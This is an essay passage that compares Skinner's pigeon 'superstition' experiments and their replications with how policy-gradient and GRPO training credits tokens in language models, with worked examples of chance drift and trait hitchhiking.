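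Even an unpredictable ritual would not show that accidental reward produced it, because a bird's past or the layout of its cage might make it hop in ways that would surprise an observer who knew neither. Skinner needed to show that the movement that happened to coincide with food became more frequent, and the 1971 records show the opposite in three birds. A letter in the Association for Psychological Science's *Letter/Observer Forum* makes the related point that the rituals looked much less individual once other investigators had kept detailed records of them. Staddon has since argued that Skinner convinced his readers partly by inviting them to empathise with the pigeon, which behaves "as if" it had a theory about the food. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* notes that a standard textbook of applied behaviour analysis still cites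 the 1948 experiment as a powerful demonstration of accidental reward.

The two sides also watched for very different lengths of time. A half-hour lecture demonstration with food every twenty seconds contains 90 feedings. Only one of the four pigeons in the 1971 experiment was pecking the wall by its 90th feeding, and the slowest needed more than 2,000. An audience watching one of the others might well have seen a ritual that nobody could have predicted. Staddon and Simmelhag allowed that a few coincidences between a movement and food might produce a superstition that fades. They reported how behaviour changed from session to session but not which movement came before each of the first few feedings, so their results leave open whether accidental reward can shape a pigeon's behaviour for the first few minutes.

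## When does accidental reward shape behaviour in animals and people?

Skinner saw different rituals in different pigeons, but Staddon and Simmelhag saw nearly every pigeon end up pecking the wall. Timberlake and Lucas ran nine experiments to test three explanations for this difference. Accidental reward would lead different birds to settle on different movements, while stimulus substitution would lead them to peck. Timberlake and Lucas came to favour the third, that food given at regular intervals brings out the many movements pigeons normally use to look for food.

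### The same movements in nearly every bird

In most of the experiments, the birds got free food every 15 seconds, 40 times a day, for about 20 days. The chamber was about 80 centimetres across, so a bird had room to move away from the food hopper. Every three seconds, an observer noted what the bird was doing.

The four birds in the first experiment behaved almost identically. After eating, they often circled away from the hopper. Then they came back and moved along the wall around it until the next feeding, stepping from side to side, swinging their necks, bobbing their heads and bumping the wall with their breasts. This wall-directed behaviour appeared within the first two sessions (80 feedings). Each bird had its own style. Some scratched at the wall more and others swung their necks more, so an observer looking for individual rituals could have found them.

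The second experiment made accidental reward of a particular movement more likely. Timberlake and Lucas used earned food to train two birds to peck the wall and two to turn in circles. After three days, they made the food free. The birds were already pecking or turning at a high rate, so food should often have arrived during the trained movement and kept it going. Instead, both movements declined quickly and wall-directed behaviour took over, although the birds trained to turn still moved about more than the others. The observer did not know which bird had learned which movement.

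One of Skinner's birds changed from hopping to walking after he stopped the food and restarted it, and he took this as another sign that chance picks the movement. But when Timberlake and Lucas withheld food from four birds for 12 sessions and then restarted it, all four went back to wall-directed behaviour.

Making food depend on the birds' behaviour had surprisingly weak effects. In one experiment, a bird got its food at once if it stayed close to the hopper for three seconds, and otherwise had to wait until the end of an 18-second cycle. This did not consistently increase wall-directed behaviour. In another, four new birds lost the next feeding if they stayed near the hopper after the first three seconds. All four still began by stepping and bobbing along the wall. One soon switched to standing off to the side, two gradually changed to circling and bobbing towards the middle of the chamber,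 and one kept stepping and bobbing along the wall even though it lost food. Because these rules changed the behaviour so little, a few coincidental feedings are unlikely to have created it.

Stimulus substitution did not explain the results well either, because pecking was rare. Four birds of the usual strain received 50 sessions, and two eventually pecked in about 20 per cent of observations. One of four birds from another strain pecked persistently. Timberlake and Lucas then put the hopper in the middle of the floor, where a pigeon would normally find grain. Two of four birds spent most of their time circling with their heads towards the floor, as pigeons do when they search for scattered seed. The other two still spent time bobbing at the wall.

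The searching explanation therefore fits the circling well but the wall-directed behaviour less well, since pigeons do not find seed by bumping into walls. Timberlake and Lucas noted a resemblance to young pigeons begging for food and left the question open. *Effects of prior response-contingent reinforcement on superstitious behavior* (Eldridge, Pear and colleagues, 1988) offers a simpler reason for the birds to gather at the wall. The hopper opens for only a few seconds, so a bird already beside it eats sooner and gets more. Birds therefore have a real incentive to be near the hopper at the end of the interval. They have no such incentive just after eating, so accidental reward can shape their behaviour more freely then.

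### A trained movement that outlasted its training

Eldridge and colleagues blackened the heads of three pigeons with shoe polish so that a computer with two cameras could track them. The birds first had 10 to 13 sessions in which free food arrived every 15 seconds, and all three moved back and forth near the hopper.

The experimenters then trained the birds to make a movement that none of them had made before, raising the head into an invisible sphere, three centimetres wide, near the back of the chamber. After training, a bird could earn food this way once every 15 seconds, and all three learned to go to the sphere between feedings. After 13 to 40 sessions, the experimenters went back to delivering food regardless of what the birds did.

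Within a few sessions, the old movements near the hopper returned, but the birds kept making trips to the sphere. By the end, they headed towards the sphere just after eating and came back to the hopper several seconds before the next feeding. This sequence was regular in two birds and weaker in the third. It lasted for 1,200 to nearly 2,000 free feedings, at 60 feedings a session.

Food almost never came right after a trip to the sphere, so Skinner's account does not directly explain why the trips lasted. Eldridge and colleagues suggest that the food rewarded a chain, in which the trip led to movements at the hopper and food followed those movements, so that some of the strengthening reached the trip as well. The trips might also have been left over from training and slow to fade. The third bird is evidence against simple fading, because its trips had virtually disappeared by the 18th session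 and then partly recovered over the next nine, while the food was still free. But this is one bird out of three, and the experiment cannot separate a chain from other after-effects of training. It does show that the birds' history affected what they did under free food, mainly in the part of the interval where they were free to do anything.

### A coloured light that happened to be on

Accidental reward may also cause a signal to affect behaviour when the signal is unrelated to the reward. In 1957, Morse and Skinner trained a pigeon to peck an orange disc for food, which became available at irregular times, on average once every 30 minutes. A blue light that had no connection with the food appeared behind the disc for a few minutes once an hour, according to *Some Discriminative Functions of An Incidental Stimulus Adventitiously Associated with Reinforcement* (Cuellar, 1972), a thesis that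 repeated the experiment.

Even so, the bird's rate of pecking came to change when the disc turned blue. In a passage from *Cumulative Record*, reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, Morse and Skinner explain that a light that happens to be present when a response earns food may gain control over the response. They called this a "positive sensory superstition". Food was so infrequent that most blue periods would have passed without any, and a single feeding during one of the first few could have made food seem unusually likely when the disc was blue.

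However, pigeons will also peck a lit disc simply because it comes before food. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* raises this as a problem for several experiments with coloured lights, including this one. The coincidence of light and food may well have changed the bird's behaviour by making the light a signal for food, rather than by rewarding pecking.

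### Can a pigeon tell whether it caused something?

In 1978, Peter Killeen tested whether pigeons could tell if they had caused a change themselves, an ability that Staddon and Simmelhag thought Skinner had underestimated. A pigeon pecked a lit disc in the middle of a panel. Sometimes a peck turned the light off, and sometimes the light went off on its own. Two side discs then lit up. The right-hand disc gave food if the bird had turned the light off, and the left-hand disc gave food if it had not. The birds chose correctly in 80 to 90 per cent of trials, according to *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability* (Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, 2023).

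Killeen used signal detection theory, which separates how well an observer can tell two situations apart from which answer the observer prefers when in doubt. A pigeon has to rely on clues such as how recently it pecked. The invented counts below show how recent the last peck seemed to a bird when the light went off, in 100 trials of each kind.

| How recent the last peck seemed | The bird caused the change | The apparatus caused the change |
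|---|---|---|
| Just now | 60 | 5 |
| A moment ago | 30 | 15 |
| Some time ago | 10 | 80 |

If both correct answers earn the same reward, the bird does best to answer "I did it" in the first two rows. It then correctly claims 90 of the 100 changes it caused and wrongly claims 20 of the 100 the apparatus caused. That makes 170 correct answers out of 200, or 85 per cent.

If a correct "I didn't do it" earns three grains and a correct "I did it" earns one, then in the middle row claiming earns 30 grains and denying earns 45, so the bird should deny. It now wrongly claims only 5 changes, but it also denies causing 40 that it did cause. If instead a correct "I did it" earns ten grains and a correct "I didn't do it" earns one, then even in the bottom row claiming earns 100 grains and denying earns 80. The bird should then claim every change, including the 100 it did not cause. It would look very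 superstitious, although it can tell the two situations apart as well as before.

Gomes-Ng and colleagues use one formula for accuracy and another for bias. Call the correct answers and errors on the bird's own changes C₁ and E₁, and those on the other changes C₂ and E₂:

log d = ½ log₁₀ (C₁/E₁ × C₂/E₂)

log b = ½ log₁₀ (C₁/E₁ × E₂/C₂)

With equal rewards, log d is ½ log₁₀ (9 × 4), or 0.78. When denying brings three times as much reward, log d barely changes, to 0.73, but log b falls from 0.18, a slight preference for claiming, to −0.55, a strong preference for denying. Killeen's birds shifted in this way towards whichever answer brought more reward. They were also more likely to claim a change that came soon after a peck.

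Killeen concluded that superstition reflects a bias in how an animal responds, not a failure to detect causes. On this view, a hungry pigeon might hop before meals because hopping takes little effort and food is very valuable to it, even if it could usually tell that hopping makes no difference.

However, Skinner's pigeons received food, while Killeen's had to judge whether they had turned off a light. Gomes-Ng and colleagues repeated Killeen's test with six pigeons, using three outcomes: the light going off, three seconds of darkness and three seconds of food. Accuracy was highest for the light, lower for darkness and close to chance for food. Extra training did not reliably improve it. They point out that the birds did not generally prefer the "I did it" disc, as they should have if they mistook free food for earned food. Instead, each bird leaned towards the right-hand disc, whatever it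 meant, perhaps because it was easier to reach from the perch.

The result for food is hard to interpret because a bird has to turn away from the discs to eat, and by the time it answers it may have forgotten whether it pecked just before the food came. Killeen's conclusion is therefore well supported for changes in a light, but it is still uncertain whether pigeons can tell if their own pecks produced food, which is what matters for Skinner's experiment.

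### People who try to control a random outcome

Ono (1987), in *Superstitious behavior in humans*, put 20 students, one at a time, in a booth with three large levers. Points appeared on a counter regardless of what the student did, at fixed or irregular intervals averaging 30 or 60 seconds. A red lamp and a buzzer accompanied each point. Coloured signals also came and went independently of the points. Ono did not ask the students to do anything in particular.

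Three of the 20 students developed persistent superstitious behaviour, which Ono describes in an abstract reprinted by Behaviorist Book Club, a website for behaviour analysts. One student gave a lever a few short pulls and then a long one. Another touched many things in the booth. The third showed a bias that Ono classed as a sensory superstition, the kind that Morse and Skinner had described. Most students showed no consistent superstition, so free rewards alone do not reliably produce rituals in people.

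People behave differently when they are trying to find out what works. In *The Development of Superstitions in Uncontrollable Environment* (Lu, Teng and Zhang, 2024), 281 people each played 100 rounds of an online game in which they looked for gems by typing sequences with four keys. The gems came at random, with a chance of 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent depending on the group, whatever the player typed.

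Players felt more in control the more often they won, although this levelled off once they won half the time. In every group except the 90 per cent group, players were at least 15 percentage points more likely to repeat a sequence after a win than after a loss. Players with higher reward rates settled on a smaller set of sequences. In the half of the study where players gave ratings during the game, expecting a win predicted a stronger feeling of control, and feeling in control predicted higher expectations over the next ten rounds. This resembles Skinner's feedback loop but involves beliefs as well as behaviour.

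The repeated sequences are good evidence that a random reward can strengthen the behaviour just before it, at least for a round or two. But Lu and colleagues had asked the players to look for rewarding sequences, so the players may have repeated a winning one to test a theory, which a pigeon presumably doesn't do. Instructions also mattered in an experiment by Aeschleman and colleagues, described in the review of response-independent schedules. Some people were told to prevent the word "bad" from appearing on a screen, though it appeared regardless of what they did. Those who saw it only every six minutes reported more control than those who saw it every six seconds. When an unwanted event is rare, almost anything a person does to prevent it will seem to work.

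### Free rewards and delayed rewards

Accidental reward should be powerful if learning depends only on contiguity, meaning how closely reward follows an action. Hammond (1980) tested this with 57 rats that pressed a lever for water (*The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*). He set one probability of water for each second in which the rat pressed and another for each second in which it did not. ΔP is the first probability minus the second. In an invented example, water follows a press 10 per cent of the time and never comes otherwise, so ΔP is 0.1. If the rat also gets water in 10 per cent of the seconds without a press, ΔP falls to zero, although each press is as likely as before to bring water.

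Adding free rewards reduces responding, whereas the rats should have kept pressing if only contiguity mattered. Behaviorist Book Club sums up Hammond's result as evidence that contingency itself controls the rate of response. But contiguity could still explain the result, because free water also arrives just after the rat has been resting, sniffing or grooming, so it may strengthen those activities until they crowd out the pressing.

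Some evidence from pigeons fits this idea of crowding out. Epstein (1980), in *Resurgence of Responding after Cessation of Response Independent Reinforcement*, found that pecking fell nearly to zero when food no longer depended on anything the birds could see or do. When the food stopped altogether, pecking returned at nearly 200 pecks a minute before declining again, so the free food had suppressed the habit without erasing it. Whichever explanation is right, steady free rewards tend to weaken a habit that earned rewards built up.

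Delay also weakens a habit. The same review describes an experiment by Catania and Cutts in which people could press two buttons, only one of which ever produced a reward. Most people pressed both. A press on the useless button often came shortly before a press that earned a reward, so the reward may have strengthened both. Catania and Cutts then added a delay so that a press on the useless button could no longer come right before a reward, and people pressed it much less or stopped altogether. According to the review, changing the rules may also have affected behaviour in other ways. Still, this is some of the best evidence that accidental reward shapes behaviour, because the experimenters removed the coincidence and the behaviour declined.

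### Where the evidence is strong

The evidence for accidental reward is strongest when the learner already performs the behaviour often and a reward follows it closely. Examples include the useless button and the players who repeated winning sequences. Gomes-Ng and colleagues also cite studies in which pigeons that had earned food for only three pecks kept pecking after the food became free. Even in such cases, the effect is often partial or temporary. In many experiments that switched from earned to free food, pecking declined, often almost to zero. In some experiments where it lasted, a lit disc may have been enough to make the birds peck.

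There is much weaker evidence that accidental reward creates lasting new rituals, as Skinner claimed. Pigeons that get food regardless of what they do mostly converge on similar movements, and in Timberlake and Lucas's experiments these movements appeared at first even in birds that lost food by making them. Ono (1990), in *Superstitious behavior in humans and nonhumans*, questions whether these later pigeon experiments replicate Skinner's, because they emphasise behaviour that has already settled. The objection is reasonable, and a few early coincidences may well have shaped the behaviour of Skinner's birds for a while. But most of Timberlake and Lucas's birds had settled into wall-directed behaviour within a few sessions, so any such effect was probably short-lived.

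## Does one reward for a whole sequence credit every token in it?

In any single sample, a policy-gradient rule credits every token in a completion equally, including the greeting, the decisive step and the final full stop. Over many samples, a token that doesn't affect the reward gains as much as it loses, so its average change is zero. A useless phrase can still gain by luck, and the same mathematics gives a rough estimate of how much.

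### The same weight at every position

For one completion, a policy-gradient rule changes the model in proportion to

Σₜ (R − b) × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

R is the completion's reward and b is the baseline. The token at position t is aₜ, and sₜ is the prompt plus everything the model wrote before that token. π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the model gave to aₜ after sₜ. ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's internal settings to raise that probability fastest. Σₜ means that the rule does this calculation for every token and adds the results.

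The weight (R − b) does not depend on the position t, so it is the same for every token in the sequence. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) prove this for GRPO in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*. Penalties are spread equally too. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a solution that sets up a problem correctly but makes a mistake in the last step, so the correct steps get the same penalty as the wrong one.

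Tokens given equal weight can still change by different amounts. At each step, a language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token it could write, and converts the logits into probabilities. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024), a theoretical paper on learning from repeated choices, gives the update for a single choice. If the learner picks an option that had probability p, that option's logit rises by (1 − p)(R − b). If the learner picks something else, the logit falls by p(R − b). Both amounts are multiplied by the step size. If R − b and the step size are both 1, the logit of a token that had probability 0.5 rises by 0.5 when the model writes it, while the logit of a token that had probability 0.99 rises by only 0.01. The update therefore barely changes the logits of a stock phrase that the model already writes almost every time.

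For pigeons and for the people with the useless button, credit fades with delay. In reinforcement learning, a discount factor, γ, can have the same effect by shrinking the credit by the same proportion for every step between an action and its reward. With a γ of 0.99, a token ten steps before the reward would get about 90 per cent of the credit, and a token 500 steps before it would get less than 1 per cent. For language models, Chan and colleagues usually set γ to 1, which means credit does not fade, and Mishra and colleagues do the same in their derivation of GRPO.

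Fading credit is based on the assumption that whatever came just before the reward probably caused it. This is reasonable for a pigeon pecking at a disc, but it would work poorly for a mathematical solution, where a decision in the first line can determine the result. Uniform credit avoids this assumption, but it also lets accidental reward strengthen any part of the completion, whereas the pigeons' interim activities came too early for food to strengthen them directly.

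Researchers have tried to divide the credit more finely. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes one method that splits a completion into segments, each with its own advantage, and another, GRPO-λ, that varies the weight from token to token without training an additional model. Chan and colleagues used the reward model's attention weights, which show the tokens it relied on, to divide its score among the tokens.

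Singh and colleagues tested how much such precision helps. They cut each completion at five points, had the model write up to four continuations from each cut, and credited each segment with the change in the share of continuations that ended correctly. After the same number of updates on a small model, this method was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than standard GRPO. But the continuations took up 91 per cent of all the text generated. When both methods could generate the same amount of text, GRPO made 584 updates, compared with 50 for the other method, and finished 14.3 points ahead. In this test, many crude updates worked better than a few precise ones, which is possible because the errors in crude updates tend to average out. The test covered only small models and mathematics problems.

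### Why a useless phrase gains nothing on average

Suppose that at one point in a text, the model writes a certain phrase with probability p and something else otherwise. Let Q₁ be the average reward when it writes the phrase there, and Q₀ the average reward when it does not, both starting from the same preceding text. With probability p, the phrase appears and its logit rises by (1 − p)(Q₁ − b) on average. With probability 1 − p, the phrase does not appear and its logit falls by p(Q₀ − b) on average. Together these give

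expected change = p(1 − p)(Q₁ − b) − (1 − p)p(Q₀ − b) = p(1 − p)(Q₁ − Q₀)

The baseline cancels out, so it does not change the average update. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) shows the same for a related training rule, the natural policy gradient. If the reward is 0 or 1, the average reward is the probability of a reward, so Q₁ − Q₀ is ΔP for this choice. A phrase that leaves the chance of a reward unchanged therefore has an expected update of zero.

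Suppose the model answers a question correctly 60 per cent of the time whatever its opening words are. It opens with "Great question!" 30 per cent of the time, and the baseline is 0.5. When the phrase appears, its logit rises by 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.07, on average. When it does not appear, its logit falls by 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.03, on average. The rise happens in 30 per cent of samples and the fall in 70 per cent, so each contributes 0.021 and they cancel on average.

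The other tokens in the completion do not bias this result. The earlier tokens are the same in both cases, so whatever they contributed to the reward affects Q₁ and Q₀ equally. The later tokens vary, but their average effect on the reward is the same in both cases unless the phrase changes what comes next, and then the phrase deserves some credit. The argument depends on drawing each token at random, much as a drug trial assigns patients to the drug or a placebo by coin toss. Skinner's hopping bird timed its hops by its last meal rather than at random, so its behavior did not allow this comparison.

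Cheng and colleagues used the same reasoning to estimate a single token's effect on success. They had the model write 256 continuations from just after the token and 256 from just before it, and compared the success rates. In the second set, the model picks the same token with probability p, so the difference between the rates is only 1 − p times ΔP. They divided by 1 − p to get ΔP for that token at that position.

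In a single sample, a token's update depends heavily on the other tokens. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits the update into a part due to the token's own contribution and a part due to every other token, and calls the second part "aliased credit". In a long completion, aliased credit can be far larger than the part due to the token itself. A greeting that contributes nothing still gets a full-size update, and its direction depends entirely on how well the rest of the answer went. Only averaging over many samples removes the aliased credit.

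### How a group baseline measures contingency

GRPO has to work with a handful of completions for each prompt, so it estimates these averages from small numbers. Let Aᵢ be the advantage of completion i, before GRPO divides it by the standard deviation, and let fᵢ be 1 if the completion has some feature, such as the greeting, and 0 if it does not. The net push on the feature from a group of G completions is the average of Aᵢ × fᵢ. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, because each is a reward minus the group's average. Subtracting the feature's average, f̄, from every fᵢ therefore changes nothing:

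(1/G) Σᵢ Aᵢ fᵢ = (1/G) Σᵢ Aᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

The right-hand side is the covariance between advantage and the presence of the feature. It is positive if the feature is more common in the better completions, negative if more common in the worse ones, and zero if equally common in both. Cheng and colleagues derive the general form of this result, in which a feature can be any direction of change in the model. They conclude that the group update cancels whatever right and wrong completions share and keeps what distinguishes them.

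When the feature and the reward are both yes-or-no matters, the covariance has a familiar form. Let p now be the share of the group's completions that have the feature, r₁ the success rate among those completions, and r₀ the success rate among the rest. The share that both have the feature and are right is p × r₁. If the feature and success were unrelated, that share would be p times the overall success rate, which is p × r₁ + (1 − p) × r₀. The covariance is the difference between the two:

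covariance = p r₁ − p[p r₁ + (1 − p) r₀] = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀) = p(1 − p)ΔP

A group baseline thus makes the update proportional to the contingency within the group. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when half the completions have the feature and zero when all or none do. If every completion opens with the same greeting, the group has no completions without it for comparison, so the greeting gets no net update.

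Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study training in which the program that checks answers makes mistakes. They find that the direction of learning depends on the probability that the checker passes a right answer minus the probability that it passes a wrong one, which is ΔP with "giving a right answer" as the behaviour. When ΔP is 0.5, their theory predicts that learning takes about twice as long as with a perfect checker but reaches the same result. When ΔP is below zero, the model learns to give wrong answers.

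### Eight completions and a stock phrase

Suppose the model answers one question eight times and gets four answers right. Four of the eight completions open with a stock phrase that has no effect on the answer. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, every right completion has an advantage of +0.5 and every wrong one has −0.5.

If two of the four completions with the phrase are right and two are wrong, ΔP is zero. The two increases and two decreases in the phrase's logit cancel out.

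If a different rule trained the model on the four right answers alone, the two with the phrase would push its logit up, and only the two that opened with something else would push it down. If the model had given the phrase a probability of 0.4, its logit would rise by 0.6 twice and fall by 0.4 twice, a net gain of 0.4 before averaging. The phrase would gain credit only because it appeared in half the right answers when the model's probabilities predicted 40 per cent. At a probability of 0.5 the pushes would cancel, and at 0.6 the logit would fall. Positive-only training therefore responds to chance variation in how often a phrase appears, even when the phrase is equally common in right and wrong answers. This may be part of why it boosted template tokens in Cheng and colleagues' comparison.

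Even with a group baseline, the phrase can get credit by chance. If three of the four completions with the phrase are right and only one of the four without it is, the success rates are 0.75 and 0.25, so ΔP is 0.5 and the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125. GRPO then makes the phrase more likely, even though the phrase had no effect on the answers.

There are 70 ways to distribute four phrases among eight completions. If the phrase has no effect, all 70 are equally likely.

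| Right answers among the four with the phrase | Ways this can happen | ΔP | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | +1 | +0.25 |
| 3 | 16 | +0.5 | +0.125 |
| 2 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 16 | −0.5 | −0.125 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.25 |

Chance produces an uneven split in 34 of the 70 cases, nearly half. The phrase gains in 17 of them and loses by the same amounts in the other 17. A group of eight is therefore a very poor test of whether a phrase helps, but it is not biased in the phrase's favour.

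### Phrases that accompany good answers

A phrase can also become more common without gaining any credit of its own. Suppose a model checks its working in 50 of 100 completions, and gets 80 per cent of the checked answers right and 20 per cent of the others. It writes "To sum up" in 30 of the completions with a check and 10 of those without. The phrase has no effect on the answer, but 26 of the 40 completions with it are right (65 per cent), against 24 of the 60 without it (40 per cent), so ΔP over whole completions is 0.25.

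The phrase comes after the check, however, so its expected update compares only completions that made the same choice about checking. After a check, the success rate is 80 per cent with or without the phrase, so the phrase's average update is zero. The credit goes to the decision to check. But if training makes the model check in 90 completions out of 100, "To sum up" will appear in 56 of the 100 instead of 40. Its probability at each point in the text has not changed, but the model more often reaches the situations in which it tends to use the phrase.

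Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) name this effect in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* and give a formula for it. They show that the change in the average level of any trait of a model's text equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which training multiplied each completion's probability. This is a form of the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe natural selection. Staddon and Simmelhag had compared learning to selection in general terms, and this equation applies to both. The formula exactly describes changes that have already happened, but it cannot forecast a training run because the covariance changes as the model does.

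Soubki and colleagues tested the idea by simulating a learner with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, which they trained with GRPO in groups of eight for 2,000 updates. The reward depended only on each answer's hidden quality. A trait that happened to be more common among high-quality answers became more common during training, and a trait that was more common among low-quality answers became less common, though neither affected the reward.

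They then gave a small language model multiple-choice arithmetic questions that included another person's suggested answer, and rewarded it only for being correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. When they were right a quarter of the time or less, which is no better than a random guess among four options, it ended up no more likely to follow them than at the start. Following suggestions helped the model earn reward in the first case, so the habit was not superstitious, even though the reward depended only on correctness.

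In another model, trained on school mathematics, Soubki and colleagues tracked five internal features that had almost no correlation with reward at the start. Over 20 updates, these features stayed near their original levels overall, although some moved temporarily. The covariance formula predicts this for a feature without contingency, but 20 updates may be too few to reveal slow drift.

### How far luck alone can move a phrase

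Lucky and unlucky groups never cancel perfectly, but the remainder can be estimated. As a hypothetical example, suppose the model writes a useless phrase with a probability of 0.5. Each update uses 1,024 completions, as in Cheng and colleagues' training batches (128 prompts with eight completions each). Rewards of 0 and 1 are equally common and unrelated to the phrase, and the baseline is fixed at 0.5. Each completion then pushes the phrase's logit up or down by 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, with equal probability.

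The average of 1,024 such pushes has a standard deviation of 0.25 / √1,024, or about 0.0078. With a step size of 1, this is the typical change in the logit from one update. The typical total of independent random changes grows with the square root of their number, so after 1,000 updates it is 0.0078 × √1,000, or about 0.25. A change of that size moves the phrase's probability from 50 per cent to about 56 or 44 per cent, and roughly a third of phrases would move further.

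The calculation assumes that every completion faces the same choice, that the phrase's probability stays near 0.5 and that the updates are independent. It also leaves out the optimizer, which rescales updates before applying them. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would roughly double the drift. Step sizes in practice are far from 1, so the figure of 0.25 predicts little about any particular model.

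Comparing the drift with a real advantage is more informative, because the step size affects both equally. Suppose the phrase raises the chance of a reward by one percentage point, a ΔP of 0.01. Its expected gain per update is 0.25 × 0.01, or 0.0025, a third of the typical random change. But real gains grow in proportion to the number of updates, while the drift grows in proportion to its square root. After 1,000 updates, the gains would total about 2.5, ten times the typical drift, if the rate stayed constant, though it would slow as the phrase became nearly certain. Over the same 1,000 updates, the typical drift is about as large as the gain from a ΔP of 0.001.

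Even a slight scoring bias toward a phrase should therefore outweigh chance in a long training run with large batches. Chance is a more plausible explanation when the run is short or when few completions have an opportunity to use the phrase, since fewer samples mean more noise. Rad and colleagues compare this noise to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a small population, and note that the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of completions in a group.

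Training can amplify chance differences between equally correct answers. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which three single-token answers were all correct and equally likely at the start. Random sampling made one of them slightly more common, and GRPO training then pushed the model towards a single answer until the variety disappeared, though accuracy stayed high.

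The update rule explains this loop. Suppose correct answer A has a probability of 0.4, correct answer B has 0.2, and wrong answers make up the other 0.4. The success rate is 0.6, so a correct answer has an advantage of 1 − 0.6, or 0.4. The model writes A twice as often as B, so A is reinforced twice as often. On average, A's logit rises by 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, and B's by 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.08. The gap between these equally good answers keeps widening until wrong answers are so rare that the advantage disappears.

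This is the closest parallel in the mathematics to Skinner's feedback loop, because chance determines which answer gets ahead and reward then reinforces it. But here the reward depends on the response, since both answers are better than the wrong ones. The loop also arises only when a single choice determines both the arbitrary difference and whether the answer is correct. If the model first picks a greeting and then answers equally well after any greeting, Q₁ equals Q₀ and the reward does not, on average, make the greeting more or less likely. A long completion consists of many separate choices, so the loop probably acts more strongly on whole methods of solution than on greetings.

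### When every completion gets the same reward

For a language model, the simplest equivalent of Skinner's clock is a reward of 1 for every completion. Without a baseline, this reward makes whatever the model writes more likely. If the phrase has probability p = 0.5, its logit rises by 0.5 whenever it appears and falls by 0.5 whenever it does not. These changes cancel on average, but a batch is rarely split exactly in half. If the phrase appears in 530 of 1,024 completions, its logit rises by about 0.018 simply because it appeared in more than half of them.

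The next batch comes from a model that is slightly more likely to write the phrase. Nothing pulls the probability back towards one half, so it wanders. The typical change per update is 0.5 / √1,024, or about 0.016, so the typical net change after 1,000 updates is about 0.49, twice the drift in the earlier illustration. The random changes also shrink as the probability approaches 0 or 1, so a phrase whose probability gets close to 1 tends to stay there. Such a learner would develop individual habits under constant reward, as Skinner thought his pigeons did, but it would lose behaviours by chance as often as it strengthened them.

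A group baseline removes this drift completely. If all eight rewards are 1, their average is 1 and every advantage is zero. Mishra and colleagues and Singh and colleagues both note that a group whose answers are all right or all wrong contributes nothing to training.

The protection is exact only when the rewards within a group are equal. If a scorer gave out 0s and 1s at random, the average push would still be zero, but the uneven splits in the table would return. Training software can weaken the cancelling further. According to Cheng and colleagues, most of it randomly divides each batch into mini-batches and updates the model after each one. This can scatter the eight completions of one prompt, so the advantages within a mini-batch no longer add up to zero. Suppose the first mini-batch contains two right completions with the stock phrase and one wrong completion without it. All three push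 the phrase up, and any opposing pushes come after the model has already changed.

### How an update reaches other contexts

So far, each choice has had its own logit. In a real model, the same parameters produce the logits for every token in every text, so an update that makes a phrase more likely after one prompt also changes its probability after others. Cheng and colleagues estimate that, to a first approximation, the change in one token's log probability is a sum over all the tokens in the batch. Each token in the batch contributes its advantage multiplied by the overlap between its gradient and the first token's gradient.

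The overlap is large mainly when the two tokens are the same word, the model represents the preceding texts similarly, and it was unsure of the word in both places. The overlap includes a factor of (1 − p) for each place, where p is the probability the model gave the word there. If p is 0.5 in both places, the two factors multiply to 0.25. If p is 0.99 in both, they multiply to 0.0001 and the update barely carries over. Two different words usually have very little overlap. These results are for the model's last layer alone, which Cheng and colleagues used as a stand-in for the whole model. For about 70 per cent of tokens, updating only that layer moved the probability in the same direction as updating the entire model.

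If "Great" gains by luck as the opening word of an answer about fractions, it will also become somewhat more likely to open an answer about the French Revolution, provided the model represents the two openings similarly and was undecided in both. But if the word gains on the fractions question and loses on a percentages question in the same batch, the two updates change much the same parameters in opposite directions and largely cancel. A common opening therefore comes closer to the earlier assumption that all 1,024 completions bear on one choice, whereas luck in a word that suits only one prompt averages out over only eight completions. Any change that remains applies wherever the model is similarly undecided, including in conversations that no scorer rated.

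## What does training do to tokens that did not help?

Over many samples, a token that does not affect the reward should gain as much probability as it loses. To see what happens in practice, Cheng and colleagues recorded the probability of every token immediately before and after a GRPO update. They trained three models from Alibaba's Qwen family: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specialises in mathematics, and the general-purpose Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of adjustable settings.) Each batch contained eight completions for each of 128 mathematics problems. A program marked the final answers right or wrong, and the reward included nothing for length or format.

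### Tokens that move against their own completion

Right and wrong completions had almost the same proportions of tokens that became more likely, became less likely or did not change, and the changes were similar in size. Nearly half of the tokens became less likely although their completion had a positive advantage, or more likely although it had a negative one. Cheng and colleagues call this token flipping.

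Flipping happens because an update to one token also changes the probability of the same word elsewhere. Suppose four of eight completions are right, so each right one has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. Three right completions and one wrong one start a step with "So", at points that the model represents in nearly the same way. The net push on "So" is +2, so it becomes more likely even in the wrong completion. If two right and two wrong completions had used it, the pushes would have cancelled.

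Cheng and colleagues tested this explanation by leaving selected tokens out of an update and checking how this changed another token's probability. Leaving out random tokens lowered it about half the time, as expected by chance. Leaving out copies of the same word that the model had also been unsure of lowered it about 75 per cent of the time. Most of the flipping disappeared when they trained only on correct completions.

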